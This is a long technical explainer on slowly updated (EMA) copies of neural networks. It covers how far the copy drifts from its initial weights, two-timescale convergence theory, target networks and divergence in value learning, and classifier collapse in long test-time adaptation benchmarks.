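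The update rate can also fall and rise again. *S-JEPA* (2026), a method for learning from speech, switches between 0.001 and 0.0001 about every 20,000 steps. The copy is meant to catch up with the live network during the fast periods and provide nearly stationary targets during the slow ones. The slow targets barely change from one step to the next, but over a whole slow period the rates add up to about 2, and the copy from the start of the period contributes only about 14% of the copy at the end. Because neither rate is zero, the sum of the rates grows without limit if the alternation continues.

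### The training budget as a limit

A schedule that reaches zero at the last step requires choosing the number of steps in advance. Siméoni and colleagues considered this impossible when the model and dataset are very large, because nobody could guess the right length of training. For DINOv3, they dropped its predecessor's cosine schedules and held the copy's update rate, the learning rate and other settings constant, some of them after a warm-up, so that training could continue for as long as the results improved. A constant update rate of τ = 0.001 adds up to 1,000 over a million steps, by which point the copy's starting parameters contribute less than one part in 10⁴³⁴ to its value.

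The learning rate of the live network raises the same difficulty. If it falls to zero, the live network stops changing and the copy eventually stops too, so drift is limited but neither network learns any more. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026), a comparison of ways to train image generators, recommends lowering the learning rate near the end of a fixed-length run. The benefit depends on when the lowering begins, so this is most useful when the remaining budget is known. When it isn't, the paper recommends a method that doesn't require choosing when to begin lowering the rate.

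If the number of training steps is known in advance, even a constant update rate τ can preserve most of the copy's initial parameters. Over N steps the rates add up to Nτ, so keeping 90% of the weight on the initial parameters after a million steps requires a τ of about 0.0000001. A copy updated this slowly is close to a frozen teacher, and rounding can stall it even in 32-bit numbers, as it can at higher rates in a 16-bit format. For example, a parameter of 1 in the copy does not rise at all until the matching parameter in the live network reaches about 1.6.

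Rounding aside, drift is limited here only because the run ends. If someone extends the run to ten million steps without changing τ, the initial weights' share of the copy falls from 90% to 35%. After a hundred million steps, it is about 0.003%.

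## What happens when the fast learner also learns from the copy?

In most of the uses that made slow copies popular, the live network also trains on a target or a penalty computed from the copy. The copy is still a weighted average of the live network's past, but that average alone no longer determines where the two networks go. A small τ slows their movement, and in some systems they converge only if τ is small. But a small τ cannot create a fixed point where none exists, or keep the networks near one that repels them.

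### Two speeds in one system

Two-timescale stochastic approximation extends Robbins and Monro's procedure to two sets of numbers that depend on each other, with one set updated in much larger steps than the other. Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, analysed such systems using differential equations, and later work has followed the same reasoning.

Hold the slow part s fixed and let the fast part θ run. Suppose that θ settles at a point that depends on s, and call this point f(s). If s moves very little in the time θ needs to settle, θ stays close to f(s) even while s is moving. One can then put f(s) in place of θ in the slow part's update rule, which leaves an equation in s alone. For the EMA rule it is

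s ← s + τ(f(s) − s).

Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, describes the slow part as "quasi-static" relative to the fast one. *Convergence rate of linear two-time-scale stochastic approximation* (2004) compares the effect to fixing the slow part and running the fast part forever.

"As if fixed" applies only to the short run. The lemma in the 2024 paper that treats the slow part as frozen covers a stretch of training of fixed length, during which the fast part moves almost as it would if s had stayed at its starting value. The next stretch begins with a new value of s, and a separate theorem describes how s moves over longer times. The slow part's step sizes have an infinite sum, as in Robbins and Monro's procedure, so they alone don't limit how far s can move.

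The slow part is often the one that is supposed to change. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of actor-critic methods, where the fast part, the critic, estimates how good the agent's policy is, and the slow part, the actor, is the policy itself.

Both parts converge if they stay bounded and the equation for s has a single resting point that attracts s from any starting point. Borkar points out that boundedness usually needs its own proof. Mahadevan and colleagues prove it for the case where each random sample depends on the one before, as when an agent moves through an environment. Their central lemma bounds the fast part's size by a constant times the sum of one and the largest size the slow part has reached so far, so the fast part can grow without bound only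 if the slow part does. The lemma doesn't bound the slow part, so the proof also assumes that the slow equation pulls s back from far away.

In these theorems, the ratio of the two step sizes shrinks to zero. Many training programs keep both the learning rate and τ constant, so the theory describes them only approximately. Two models simple enough to solve exactly show how good the approximation is and what happens when its assumptions fail.

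### A penalty towards the copy

Take one parameter and start both networks at zero. The reward pushes the live parameter upwards with constant strength g, and a penalty of strength b pulls it towards the copy. With learning rate a, each step is

θ ← θ + a·g − a·b(θ − s)

s ← s + τ(θ − s).

If the copy is frozen, the live parameter stops at a distance of g/b from it, where the pull balances the push. For a = 0.01 and g = b = 1, that distance is 1.

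If the copy moves, subtracting the second line from the first gives a rule for the lag L = θ − s:

L ← (1 − ab − τ)L + ag.

The lag stops changing when it reaches ag/(ab + τ). From then on, the copy moves by τ times the lag at every step, and the live parameter moves at the same speed because the lag is constant. With τ = 0.001, the lag is 0.01/0.011, or about 0.909, and both parameters move by about 0.00091 per step indefinitely.

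| Steps | Live parameter, frozen copy | Live parameter, slow copy | Slow copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.74 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 9.92 | 9.01 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 91.7 | 90.8 |

The two arrangements are almost indistinguishable after 100 steps. The live parameter that trains with the slow copy passes a distance of 1 after about 250 steps, and the copy passes that distance after about 1,200.

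Two-timescale theory describes this almost correctly. With the copy held fixed, the live parameter settles at f(s) = s + g/b, one unit ahead of the copy. The copy's update is then s ← s + τg/b, which has no resting point, so the convergence theorems do not apply. The theory predicts a lag of 1 instead of 0.909 because it assumes the live parameter has time to settle completely.

In this loop the copy holds the live network back, so a smaller τ slows them both, whereas it left the copy's final speed unchanged when the live network ignored the copy. Without the penalty, the live parameter would move by 0.01 per step, eleven times as fast. At τ = 0.0001, the lag is 0.990 and the speed is only 0.000099. A penalty ten times as strong has a similar effect on the speed. A smaller τ therefore reduces drift over a fixed number of steps, though a longer run again cancels the reduction.

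The size of the penalty doesn't show that both networks are still moving. The pull b(θ − s) corresponds to a penalty of b(θ − s)²/2, which levels off at 0.41 within a few hundred steps and stays there, so its graph would look like that of a model that had settled.

A constant push is a simplification, because most rewards have a point beyond which further change doesn't help. Suppose the push is instead 0.1 × (10 − θ), which starts at 1 and falls to zero at θ = 10. The live parameter stops at 0.91 if the copy is frozen. If the copy updates slowly, the two come to rest only at 10, where the push and the penalty are both zero. At τ = 0.001, the copy gets halfway there in about 8,300 steps. The reward now limits the total drift, but the pair still ends up where the live network would have gone with no penalty.

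### What the stability condition covers

Zhang and Ba's method, which replaces a language model's frozen reference policy with a slow copy, has this form. They approximate the pull of the KL penalty as the Fisher information matrix multiplied by the gap between the two models. This matrix measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a small parameter change in each direction. Along each of the matrix's principal directions, the lag follows the rule above, with b multiplied by the sensitivity λ in that direction. The derivation assumes that the gradient and the matrix hardly change over the steps considered.

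In the notation used here, their condition for the lag to be stable is

abλ < 2 − τ

for the most sensitive direction. If abλ is at most 1 − τ, the lag approaches its final value smoothly. Between 1 − τ and 2 − τ it overshoots from side to side but still settles, and above 2 − τ the swings grow. In the one-parameter example ab is 0.01 and λ is 1, so the penalty could be almost 200 times as strong before the lag became unstable. The example's update rate is realistic too. Zhang and Ba recommend τ = 0.01 applied once every 10 training steps, which amounts to about 0.001 per step, and on their benchmarks this did better than a frozen reference.

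Under their approximation, the condition is exact for the lag but does not bound the total drift, though they present it as an exact condition for the stability of the training dynamics. In their joint equations for the live network and the lag, each step multiplies the live network's parameters by exactly 1, so no term shrinks the distance from the starting point. Their formula for the state after k steps also contains a term that grows with k. For one direction, the formula gives a long-run speed of τag/(abλ + τ), the same as in the example when λ is 1.

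With a frozen reference, the lag is the distance from the starting point, so a bound on the lag also limits how far the network can move. Once the reference moves, a run can satisfy the stability condition at every step and still end up arbitrarily far from where it started.

### Targets from the copy

When the copy supplies targets, as in value learning and self-training, f(s) is the point where the live network would settle if the copy stayed fixed at s, and the slow copy moves towards it. The copy stops moving only when f(s) = s. This condition does not involve τ, so changing τ cannot create, remove or shift a resting point. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes the same point about target networks in value learning, which stabilize the path of training "but do not change their destination".

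Whether the pair reaches a resting point depends on what the loop does to errors. Suppose the copy is off by a small amount e. Freeze it, train the live network until it settles, and the live network will be off by some multiple κe. Replacing the copy with the live network would complete a full round and multiply the error by κ. The slow copy goes only a fraction τ of the way at each step, so its error becomes (1 − τ)e + τκe. Each step therefore multiplies the error by

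1 + τ(κ − 1).

| κ | At τ = 0.001 | At τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | halves in 231 steps | halves in 23 steps |
| 0.5 | halves in 1,390 steps | halves in 138 steps |
| 0.9 | halves in 6,930 steps | halves in 693 steps |
| 1 | stays the same | stays the same |
| 1.2 | doubles in 3,470 steps | doubles in 347 steps |
| 2 | doubles in 693 steps | doubles in 70 steps |

With κ below 1 and these rates, the loop corrects its own errors. When κ is above 1, the loop amplifies them, and a smaller τ only makes them take longer to double. When κ is exactly 1, the loop does neither, so noise can make the pair drift away in a random walk.

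Growth by doubling is much more dangerous than the steady drift of the penalty model, and harder to catch early. With κ = 1.2 and τ = 0.001, an error grows about sevenfold in 10,000 steps, which might pass unnoticed if it started small. In 100,000 steps it grows by a factor of almost 500 million, or would if nothing else intervened. (In a real network, f is not a straight line, and a large enough error usually changes κ.)

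The row for κ = −2 shows an instability that slow updating does prevent. Each full round multiplies the error by −2, so an error of 1 becomes −2, then 4, then −8, and a program that copied the live network outright after each round would diverge. With slow updating, the copy's error starts moving from 1 towards −2 but stops near zero, because f(s) changes as the copy moves.

The live network usually won't have settled completely before the copy moves. For one parameter, this changes the speed but not the threshold. If the live parameter closes only 1% of the distance to its target per step, an error with κ = 1.2 doubles in about 3,870 steps instead of 3,470. A neural network may also be able to settle at many different points for the same targets. Borkar extends the theory to such cases, where the slow part's equation allows a range of directions instead of one. The result narrows down the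 possible long-run paths but doesn't determine which one the system takes.

### A value estimate that grows without reward

In a standard example from value learning, κ is above 1 for ordinary settings. A program uses a single parameter, θ, to estimate the values of two situations, A and B, as θ and 2θ (in the field's terms, their features are 1 and 2). A always leads to B, and there is no reward anywhere. The correct value of both is therefore zero, which θ = 0 gives exactly.

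Suppose the training data contain only the step from A to B. The target for A is the discount factor γ times the copy's estimate for B, which is 2γs. The live parameter settles at this value, so κ = 2γ. With γ = 0.9, κ is 1.8, and at τ = 0.001 the error doubles every 867 steps. A copy that starts at 1 reaches nearly 3,000 after 10,000 steps, even though there is no reward. Nothing in the data corrects the rising estimate for B, because the program never trains on what comes after B.

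If the data also contain equally many steps from B to the end of the episode, again with no reward, the live parameter has to fit targets of 2γs for A and zero for B. The best compromise is θ = 2γs/5. This gives κ = 0.36, and the same slow copy now converges quickly.

Theorists separate these cases by whether the data are on-policy, meaning that situations appear as often as they would if the agent followed the policy being evaluated. For on-policy data and estimates that are linear in the parameters, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* explains that a full round multiplies errors by at most the discount factor. *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) proves that a slowly averaged target converges in a setting of this kind. There is no such guarantee for off-policy data, even with a target network.

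Broad coverage of the situations is not enough either. *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (Chen, Clarke and Maguluri, 2022) gives an example with two situations and two actions. The data include every action in every situation equally often. The program learns the value of acting as well as possible, so each target uses the copy's highest rating for a next action. The ratings of the four combinations are a single parameter multiplied by 1, 2, 2 and 4. For positive s, the live parameter settles at 1 + 1.2γs, so κ is above 1 whenever γ is above 5/6.

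At such discount factors this loop has no resting point, because f(s) is at least 1 larger than s for every s. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, learning diverged both without a target network and with one replaced periodically. A slow copy would also diverge. With γ = 0.9, the best action's true value is 40. At τ = 0.001, a copy that starts from zero passes 40 after about 7,300 steps, and its estimate is about 149,000 after 100,000 steps.

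### When a target network does bring convergence

Target networks became standard partly because they can prevent divergence, not only delay it. The best-known test is an example that Leemon Baird published in 1995. In its usual form, rewards are zero and the features can represent the correct values exactly, yet ordinary off-policy value learning diverges. In *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) ran the example with a target network and varied how often they replaced it. Replacing it every 5 or 10 steps slowed the divergence but didn't prevent it. With intervals of 500 steps or more, training converged.

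Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, found the same with a slowly updated copy. Learning with the copy converged in all three of their versions of Baird's example, while the standard methods without a copy quickly diverged.

The explanation requires more than one parameter. Suppose the live network has two and settles at

f(s) = (1.2s₁ − s₂, s₁ − 0.4s₂).

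Full rounds shrink errors here, by 28% per round on average, because the two parameters correct each other. If the network instead trains on targets from its own current parameters, with no copy, and the first parameter learns ten times as fast as the second, the first behaves for a while as if the second were fixed. Its own factor is 1.2, so its error grows faster than the second parameter can correct it, and the pair spirals outwards. With a sufficiently slow copy, both live parameters settle before the targets have moved much, so the difference in learning speed no longer matters.

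A target network can therefore remove an instability that comes from how the live network learns, but not one that is already in f. This is consistent with the theory of Fellows and colleagues, who bound the factor by which the error changes from one replacement of the target network to the next. As the interval between replacements grows, the bound approaches the factor for a complete round but never falls below it. If that factor is 1 or more, their method does not prove convergence for any interval. They also observe that the whole procedure can be described as a series of updates to the target network alone. On this view, training optimizes the target network rather than holding it fixed as a reference.

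*Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) gives the most direct result for slow copies with a constant τ. Lee studies programs that learn the value of the best action. The best action can change during training, so no single κ describes the loop. Lee instead uses the joint spectral radius, which is the fastest long-run growth per round that any sequence of such changes could produce. If this is below 1 for complete rounds and the live network's learning rate is in a suitable range, then for every sufficiently small τ, the live network and the copy both converge to exactly the solution that complete rounds would reach. How small τ must be depends on the problem. This result is useful to anyone who uses a slow copy to find a solution, because the copy's starting point does not affect the solution reached.

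### A pull towards zero

For the two-situation example with κ = 1.8, the usual cure is ridge regularization, a penalty on the size of the live network's parameters. With a ridge of strength ρ, the live parameter minimizes (θ − 2γs)² + ρθ², so it settles at 2γs/(1 + ρ), and

κ = 2γ/(1 + ρ).

At γ = 0.9, any ridge above 0.8 brings κ below 1. With a ridge of ρ = 1, κ is 0.9, and at τ = 0.001 the error halves every 6,930 steps. The ridge works because it pulls towards zero, a reference that training does not change.

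Zhang and colleagues proved more generally that the live network and the copy converge to the same point if the live network keeps up with f(s) and f brings any two points closer together. The ridge ensures that f does this. The proof also requires the update rule to confine both networks to a large region, though this limit seldom takes effect in practice. With these additions, they proved convergence for several off-policy methods that can otherwise diverge, provided that the estimates are linear and the features are not too large.

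They found that their own copies converged on Baird's example even with the ridge set to zero, but left open whether a target network alone could be enough. The example from Chen and colleagues shows that it is not enough in general.

Adding a ridge changes the value that training converges to. If the step from A to B has a reward of 1 and γ is 0.3, training converges with or without a ridge. Without one, the live parameter settles at 1 + 0.6s, and both it and the copy eventually converge to 2.5. With ρ = 1, they converge to 0.71. Chen and colleagues object that methods of this kind in effect solve a different problem, with a much smaller discount factor. They are right in this example, because a ridge of 1 has the same effect as halving both the reward and the discount factor.

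The resting point without a ridge is not always worth preserving, however. Zhang and colleagues tested a two-state problem in which that point can be arbitrarily far from the true values, depending on how often each state appears in the data. The error is worst when one state supplies about 71% of the data. A ridge of 0.01 was too weak to keep the error bounded, but 0.02 or 0.03 was enough.

Chen and colleagues prefer to truncate the copy's estimates. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no true value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so they cap the estimates at that limit. With both truncation and a target network, training converged both on their own example and on Baird's. Truncation has no effect while the estimates stay within the limit, and it does not change the discount factor.

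Pulling the live parameter towards the copy instead of towards zero leaves the resting point unchanged. In the two-situation example, however, this only slows the growth, just as a smaller τ would. A pull of strength ρ makes the live parameter settle at (2γ + ρ)s/(1 + ρ). At γ = 0.9, this lowers κ from 1.8 to 1.4 for ρ = 1 and to 1.08 for ρ = 9, but no value of ρ brings it down to 1.

Any term that vanishes when the live network and the copy agree has the same weakness, at least with one parameter. Suppose the live parameter's average change per step is −pθ + qs. The parameter settles only if p is positive, and then κ = q/p. Such a term changes p and q by the same amount, so if q was larger than p without the term, it is still larger with it, and κ stays above 1.

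Fellows and colleagues propose terms of this kind and prove that there is always a setting with which a complete round shrinks errors. In the example with κ = 1.8, every such setting makes p negative, so the live parameter never settles. Their convergence theorem requires both that a complete round shrinks errors and that the live parameter settles, so it doesn't cover this case. The ridge and the truncation limit work here because they bring in something besides the two networks.

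### The same loop in a language model

Researchers now train language models in this kind of loop. In *Know Thyself, Teach Thyself*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to match a slowly updated copy of itself, without correct answers or a stronger teacher. The copy has an advantage over the live model because it sees examples retrieved from the model's own responses to other questions. Overall accuracy rose by 1.0 to 3.2 percentage points across the four models they tested. They warn that the model's systematic errors enter the training signal and that further training may reinforce them. They also point out that agreement between the copy and the live model is weak evidence against this, since the two share most of their errors.

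In these experiments, the teacher's update rate was 0.005 and the standard runs lasted 250 updates, so the original weights still made up 29% of the teacher at the end. An error with κ = 1.2 would have grown by only 28%, which the gains from useful examples could easily hide. After 10,000 updates at the same rate, it would have grown about 22,000-fold if κ had stayed the same. A more direct test would be to freeze the teacher, train the student until it stops changing, and check whether the student's systematic errors are larger than the teacher's.

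## What happened when slow teachers ran for a long time without labels?

In many long tests, a classifier that learned from a slow teacher ended up less accurate than it was before it started adapting. This mostly didn't show up in tests of the usual length. The evidence comes from test-time adaptation, in which an image classifier keeps training after deployment on the pictures it has to classify. For example, a classifier trained on clear photographs may have to adapt to foggy ones that nobody has labeled. In a common arrangement, the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the classifier, and it produces pseudo-labels for the live network to train on. The two networks form a feedback loop that never receives correct labels.

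### Short and long tests

The standard benchmark is ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet pictures with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur, snow and compression. Researchers usually run through all 15 at the highest severity, which takes 75,000 pictures, or about 1,172 training steps in batches of 64. With τ = 0.001, that is 1.7 half-lives of the teacher's original weights, which still make up 31% of the teacher at the end.

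*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a much longer test called CCC (Continually Changing Corruptions). Each picture has two kinds of damage, one fading as the other grows, mixed so that the difficulty stays roughly constant for an unadapted classifier. A run has 7.5 million pictures, which in batches of 64 is about 117,000 steps, or 169 half-lives at τ = 0.001.

Here, a method counts as collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the same model without adaptation. CoTTA, a popular slow-teacher method from 2022, did not collapse on a version of ImageNet-C with 750,000 images, where it scored 34.0% and the unadapted model scored 18.0%. But it collapsed on CCC at medium difficulty, scoring 7.7% against the unadapted model's 17.3%.

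### A slow teacher against a frozen one

CoTTA has several parts, so its collapse does not show what the slow teacher contributed. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) isolates the teacher by keeping only CoTTA's loss, which trains the student to match the class probabilities the teacher gives for an altered version of the picture. The paper compares a teacher updated at τ = 0.001 with one whose weights stay frozen. It repeats the comparison with the contrastive loss from another method, AdaContrast. That loss makes the network's internal descriptions of two altered versions of a picture more alike and those of different pictures less alike.

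The table gives the student's accuracy in per cent, averaged over the whole run. CCC is again at medium difficulty.

| | ImageNet-C once | ImageNet-C 20 times | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Matching loss, slow teacher | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Matching loss, frozen teacher | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive loss, slow teacher | 35.5 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| Contrastive loss, frozen teacher | 35.4 | 36.9 | 31.8 |

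After a single pass, the slow and frozen teachers performed about equally well. After 20 passes, the slow teacher did much worse, and on CCC it ruined the classifier with either loss. Its accuracy stayed close to its student's throughout, as expected of a copy that follows the student. With a frozen teacher, the two accuracies could move apart, and the student trained with the contrastive loss became clearly better than its teacher.

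The frozen teacher's weights stayed fixed, but both networks recomputed their batch normalization statistics for every batch, which helps a great deal by itself. In the paper's main tests with batches of 64, a network that recomputed these statistics without any training scored 31.4% on repeated ImageNet-C and 27.3% on CCC. The frozen teacher's results with the matching loss are almost identical, so freezing the teacher seems to have prevented harm without making the training useful. Training did add about five points with the contrastive loss.

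A teacher that never changed at all did much worse. When Sójka and colleagues put a frozen teacher into the full CoTTA method, it scored 35.4% on repeated ImageNet-C. When they also fixed the teacher's normalization statistics, the score fell to 17.6%, slightly below the unadapted model.

### When the decline began

With the slow teacher, accuracy started to fall after the second pass for the matching loss and after the third for the contrastive loss. If each pass had the usual 75,000 pictures in batches of 64, this was after about 2,300 and 3,500 steps, or 3.4 and 5.1 half-lives. By then, the original weights would have made up only about 10% and 3% of the teacher, with the rest coming from the adapting student. This fits the argument that a slow copy only delays the decline.

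If so, a slower copy should last longer. Sójka and colleagues tested this with the full AdaContrast and CoTTA methods, on 20 passes through ImageNet-C and through CIFAR10-C, a set of small pictures in ten classes with similar damage. The table again shows average accuracy in per cent.

| τ | AdaContrast, CIFAR10-C | CoTTA, CIFAR10-C | AdaContrast, ImageNet-C | CoTTA, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
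| 0.1 | 79.0 | 10.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 79.3 | 14.9 | 5.4 | 23.6 |
| 0.001 | 81.9 | 55.9 | 18.8 | 52.8 |
| 0.0005 | 83.2 | 68.6 | 25.6 | 55.1 |
| 0.0001 | 85.8 | 78.3 | 38.6 | 50.9 |
| 0 (frozen) | 85.4 | 68.4 | 40.4 | 35.4 |
| No adaptation | 56.5 | 56.5 | 18.0 | 18.0 |

On CIFAR10-C, τ = 0.0001 gave the best result in this table for both methods. Each pass covers 150,000 pictures in about 2,344 steps, so 20 passes last 6.8 half-lives at this rate.

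Sójka and colleagues then extended the CoTTA test to 100 passes, about 34 half-lives, and the copy with τ = 0.0001 fell below the frozen teacher. (The paper's main text lists the dataset for this run as ImageNet-C, but its appendix and the plot's caption list CIFAR10-C.) The slower copy's earlier advantage therefore depended on when the test stopped. The frozen teacher was also a weak baseline, since its 68.4% over 20 passes is well below the 79.1% that renormalization achieved without any training.

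### How errors can feed on themselves

Sójka and colleagues explain the decline by splitting each change in the student into the step that correct labels would have produced and the error that the teacher's wrong labels add. These errors build up in the student, and the slow teacher absorbs them. The teacher's labels then get worse, which makes the next errors larger. Freezing the teacher breaks the loop because the student's errors can no longer affect the teacher's labels.

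The algebra shows that the original weights fade from the teacher and that the student's errors enter it, but not that the errors grow. They grow only if a worse teacher produces a student that is worse still, which means κ is above 1 in the notation used earlier for feedback loops. If useful changes outweigh the errors, the same loop can improve both networks.

The negative flip rate, used here to measure accumulated error, is the share of all pictures that the original model classified correctly but the adapted model gets wrong. Averaged over four methods (AdaContrast, CoTTA, RoTTA and PETAL), it rose during most of the tests with slow teachers and stayed level in all of them with frozen teachers.

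This is good evidence that long adaptation with a slow teacher destroys some of what the model knew. However, the original model classifies only 18% of ImageNet-C pictures correctly, so the rate can't exceed 18% there. It also doesn't count pictures that the model has newly learned to classify. A second measurement supports the same conclusion. In four of six cases of collapse, the variety in the network's internal descriptions of pictures fell by roughly half.

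Hoang, Vo and Do (2023) analysed a simple case in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*. Numbers come from two overlapping groups, group 0 centred on 0 and group 1 centred on 2. The classifier assigns each new number to the group that makes it more likely, then moves its estimate of that group's centre a fraction τ of the way towards the numbers just assigned to it.

Suppose that a share ε of the numbers labelled 0 really belong to group 1. These pull the estimated centre of group 0 upwards. Let D be the true distance between the groups, and d the distance from the estimated centre of group 0 to the true centre of group 1. Hoang and colleagues prove that d changes in each step by at most

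τ × p₀ × (D − d/(1 − ε)),

where p₀ is the true share of group 0. The estimate therefore moves towards the other group whenever ε is greater than 1 − d/D. The update rate multiplies the speed of this movement but does not appear in the condition for it.

A constant share ε of wrong labels does only limited damage. With ε fixed at 10%, the estimated centre of group 0 moves from 0 to 0.2 and stops. The classifier collapses only if ε keeps rising, which can happen because the classifier labels more numbers from group 1 as 0 when the estimated centre is higher. If the groups are of equal size, the classifier ends up labelling everything 0, with an estimated centre of 1, halfway between the groups.

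Their simulation used τ = 0.05. The classifier remained accurate when its own labels were left unchanged. When the researchers flipped 10% of the labels that correctly assigned numbers to group 1, the two groups merged. The update rate was the same in both runs, so the quality of the labels decided the outcome. But the researchers introduced the errors themselves, and the theorem assumes a given error rate, so neither the simulation nor the theorem shows how often a real classifier starts such a process on its own.

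A similar pattern appeared in real classifiers. Hoang and colleagues repeated the benchmarks 20 times and also grouped pictures of the same class together, as a fixed camera might see them. RoTTA, a slow-teacher method that stores a small balanced selection of recent pictures, had an error rate of 24.6% on its first pass through CIFAR10-C. By the seventh pass it was doing worse than the unadapted model, whose error rate was 43.5%, and by the twentieth its error rate was 70.3%. By then it put almost every picture into a few classes and labelled nearly all animals "deer".

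On the same test, the error rate of another method, TRIBE, rose only from 15.3% to 18.0% over 20 passes, but within 40 passes TRIBE was collapsing too. A fixed reference evidently does not guarantee stability, since TRIBE, according to Sójka and colleagues, also uses the frozen original model as a third network to steady the other two.

### When the slow teacher won

On repeated ImageNet-C, CoTTA scored 52.8% with a slow teacher (τ = 0.001) and 35.4% with a frozen one. CoTTA had scored 36.8% on a single pass, so it must have kept learning during the repetitions. By the end of 20 passes, or nearly 34 half-lives, the teacher had followed the student to weights that performed better, and almost nothing of its original weights remained.

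A likely explanation for this is that the slow teacher's labels improved along with the student, while the frozen teacher's labels stayed at the same modest quality. Sójka and colleagues say the frozen teacher held the student back too much. CoTTA also has a safeguard that gives each of the student's weights a one-in-a-thousand chance of returning to its original value at every step. This is a less likely explanation, because CoTTA still scored 53.5% with the safeguard switched off.

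Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, also saw CoTTA improve with repetition. Their repeated test used only the four kinds of damage on which the unadapted model did worst, with 3.1% accuracy. CoTTA's accuracy rose from 18.8% on the first pass to 37.2% on the twentieth. On CCC, however, it fell below the unadapted model at easy and medium difficulty, as it had in the study by Press and colleagues.

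Length is one possible reason, since a CCC run has five times as many pictures as 20 passes through ImageNet-C. Repetition may also have helped CoTTA, because each pass through ImageNet-C repeated the same damaged pictures, whereas CCC keeps changing the crops and the damage. Sójka and colleagues expect CoTTA to collapse on ImageNet-C eventually, because its negative flip rate kept rising. That is plausible, but CoTTA still made a large net gain over the 20 passes.

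The gain also depended on batch size. With batches of 10 instead of 64, CoTTA with its slow teacher scored 3.8% on repeated ImageNet-C, while the frozen teacher scored 27.6%. The smaller batches give poorer normalization statistics and 6.4 times as many updates for the same number of images. If τ stays the same, the teacher therefore loses its original weights after far fewer images.

Across four methods, five long benchmarks and two batch sizes, the slow teacher beat the frozen one in 10 of 40 comparisons. The slow teacher left the classifier at least one percentage point less accurate than the unadapted model in 21 comparisons, while the frozen teacher did so in three, all with batches of 10. In one of those three, PETAL, a variant of CoTTA, reached 13.9% accuracy on CCC with a frozen teacher, compared with 16.8% for the unadapted model.

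Frozen teachers failed more often when the student's learning rate was too high, because fixed labels do not stop large training steps from ruining the student. At ten times the normal learning rate, RoTTA with a frozen teacher scored 4.1% on repeated ImageNet-C.

As a compromise, Sójka and colleagues let the teacher follow the student for one pass and then froze it, which preserved whatever it had learned by then, including its mistakes. CoTTA then scored 45.0% on repeated ImageNet-C, between the frozen teacher's 35.4% and the slow teacher's 52.8%. But on DomainNet-126, which takes a classifier trained on photographs and tests it on drawings and paintings, the compromise scored 49.1%, below both the 56.0% of a teacher frozen from the start and the unadapted model's 54.7%.

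### Going back to the original model

Periodically resetting the classifier to its original weights limits drift, because the network can move only so far between resets. Press and colleagues reset theirs every 1,000 steps, in a method they called RDumb. Between resets, RDumb used the training rule of an existing method, ETA, which has no teacher and makes the classifier more confident in predictions that already look reliable. On medium CCC, ETA alone scored 1.1% and RDumb scored 38.9%. RDumb matched or beat all the earlier methods they tested on every benchmark.

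Resets did little harm here because ETA adapts quickly. It reached its best accuracy on a new kind of damage after about 200 steps, so most of each 1,000-step interval between resets came after it had adapted. A method that needed 10,000 steps to learn something useful would lose its progress at each reset.

Lim and colleagues address that loss by resetting only when the classifier's predictions become concentrated in fewer classes than their recent average. They reset only the layers nearest the output unless the problem is severe. They also pull important weights towards values accumulated during earlier adaptation. When added to ETA, the full method raised accuracy on medium CCC to 41.9%, compared with 39.4% for fixed resets in their own runs. On the hardest version, it reached 17.1%, compared with 9.8% for fixed resets.

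Roy, Moulick and colleagues (2026) apply resets to a slow teacher in *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*. They first tried fixed update rates from 0.2 down to 0.001 in an existing method. The rate made almost no difference when damage was mild, but slower copies did better on average when it was severe. The best rate for severe damage varied with the kind of damage.

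Roy and colleagues slow the teacher's updates when the student's predictions are uncertain, because uncertain predictions are more often wrong. But a collapsing classifier can be confidently wrong, and this rule would then make the teacher follow it faster. To guard against that, they reset the teacher to its original weights if the student's uncertainty falls below a threshold.

PeTTA, the method Hoang and colleagues propose, tracks how far the network's internal descriptions of each class have moved from the original model's. As the distance grows, it lowers τ and pulls the student's weights more strongly towards their original values, without fully resetting them. It also penalizes the student throughout for predictions that differ from the original model's.

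Over 20 passes through ImageNet-C, PeTTA's average error was 60.5%, compared with 82.0% for the unadapted model. Without both its pull on the weights and its penalty on predictions, the error was 93.4%. Adding a pull of constant strength reduced this only to 92.9%, while adding the penalty reduced it to 68.1%. In this system, holding the outputs in place helped much more than holding the weights.

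Other groups have had mixed results with PeTTA. Hoang and colleagues report an accuracy of about 36% over 80,000 steps of CCC, compared with about 17% for the unadapted model. Lim and colleagues measured 22.6% at medium difficulty, and Sójka and colleagues measured 13.4%, which is a collapse by the usual definition. PeTTA's accuracy evidently depends heavily on the details of the test and the training settings, even though it was designed for long runs.

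### Drift or bad labels?

Freezing a teacher stops it from moving away from its starting point and stops its labels from getting worse. The comparison by Sójka and colleagues shows that the system as a whole is safer with frozen weights in most long tests, but it cannot show how much each effect contributes.

Drift alone does not cause collapse, since CoTTA's classifier improved on repeated ImageNet-C even though its teacher lost its original weights. Collapse can also happen without a slow copy, as it did when ETA ran on CCC.

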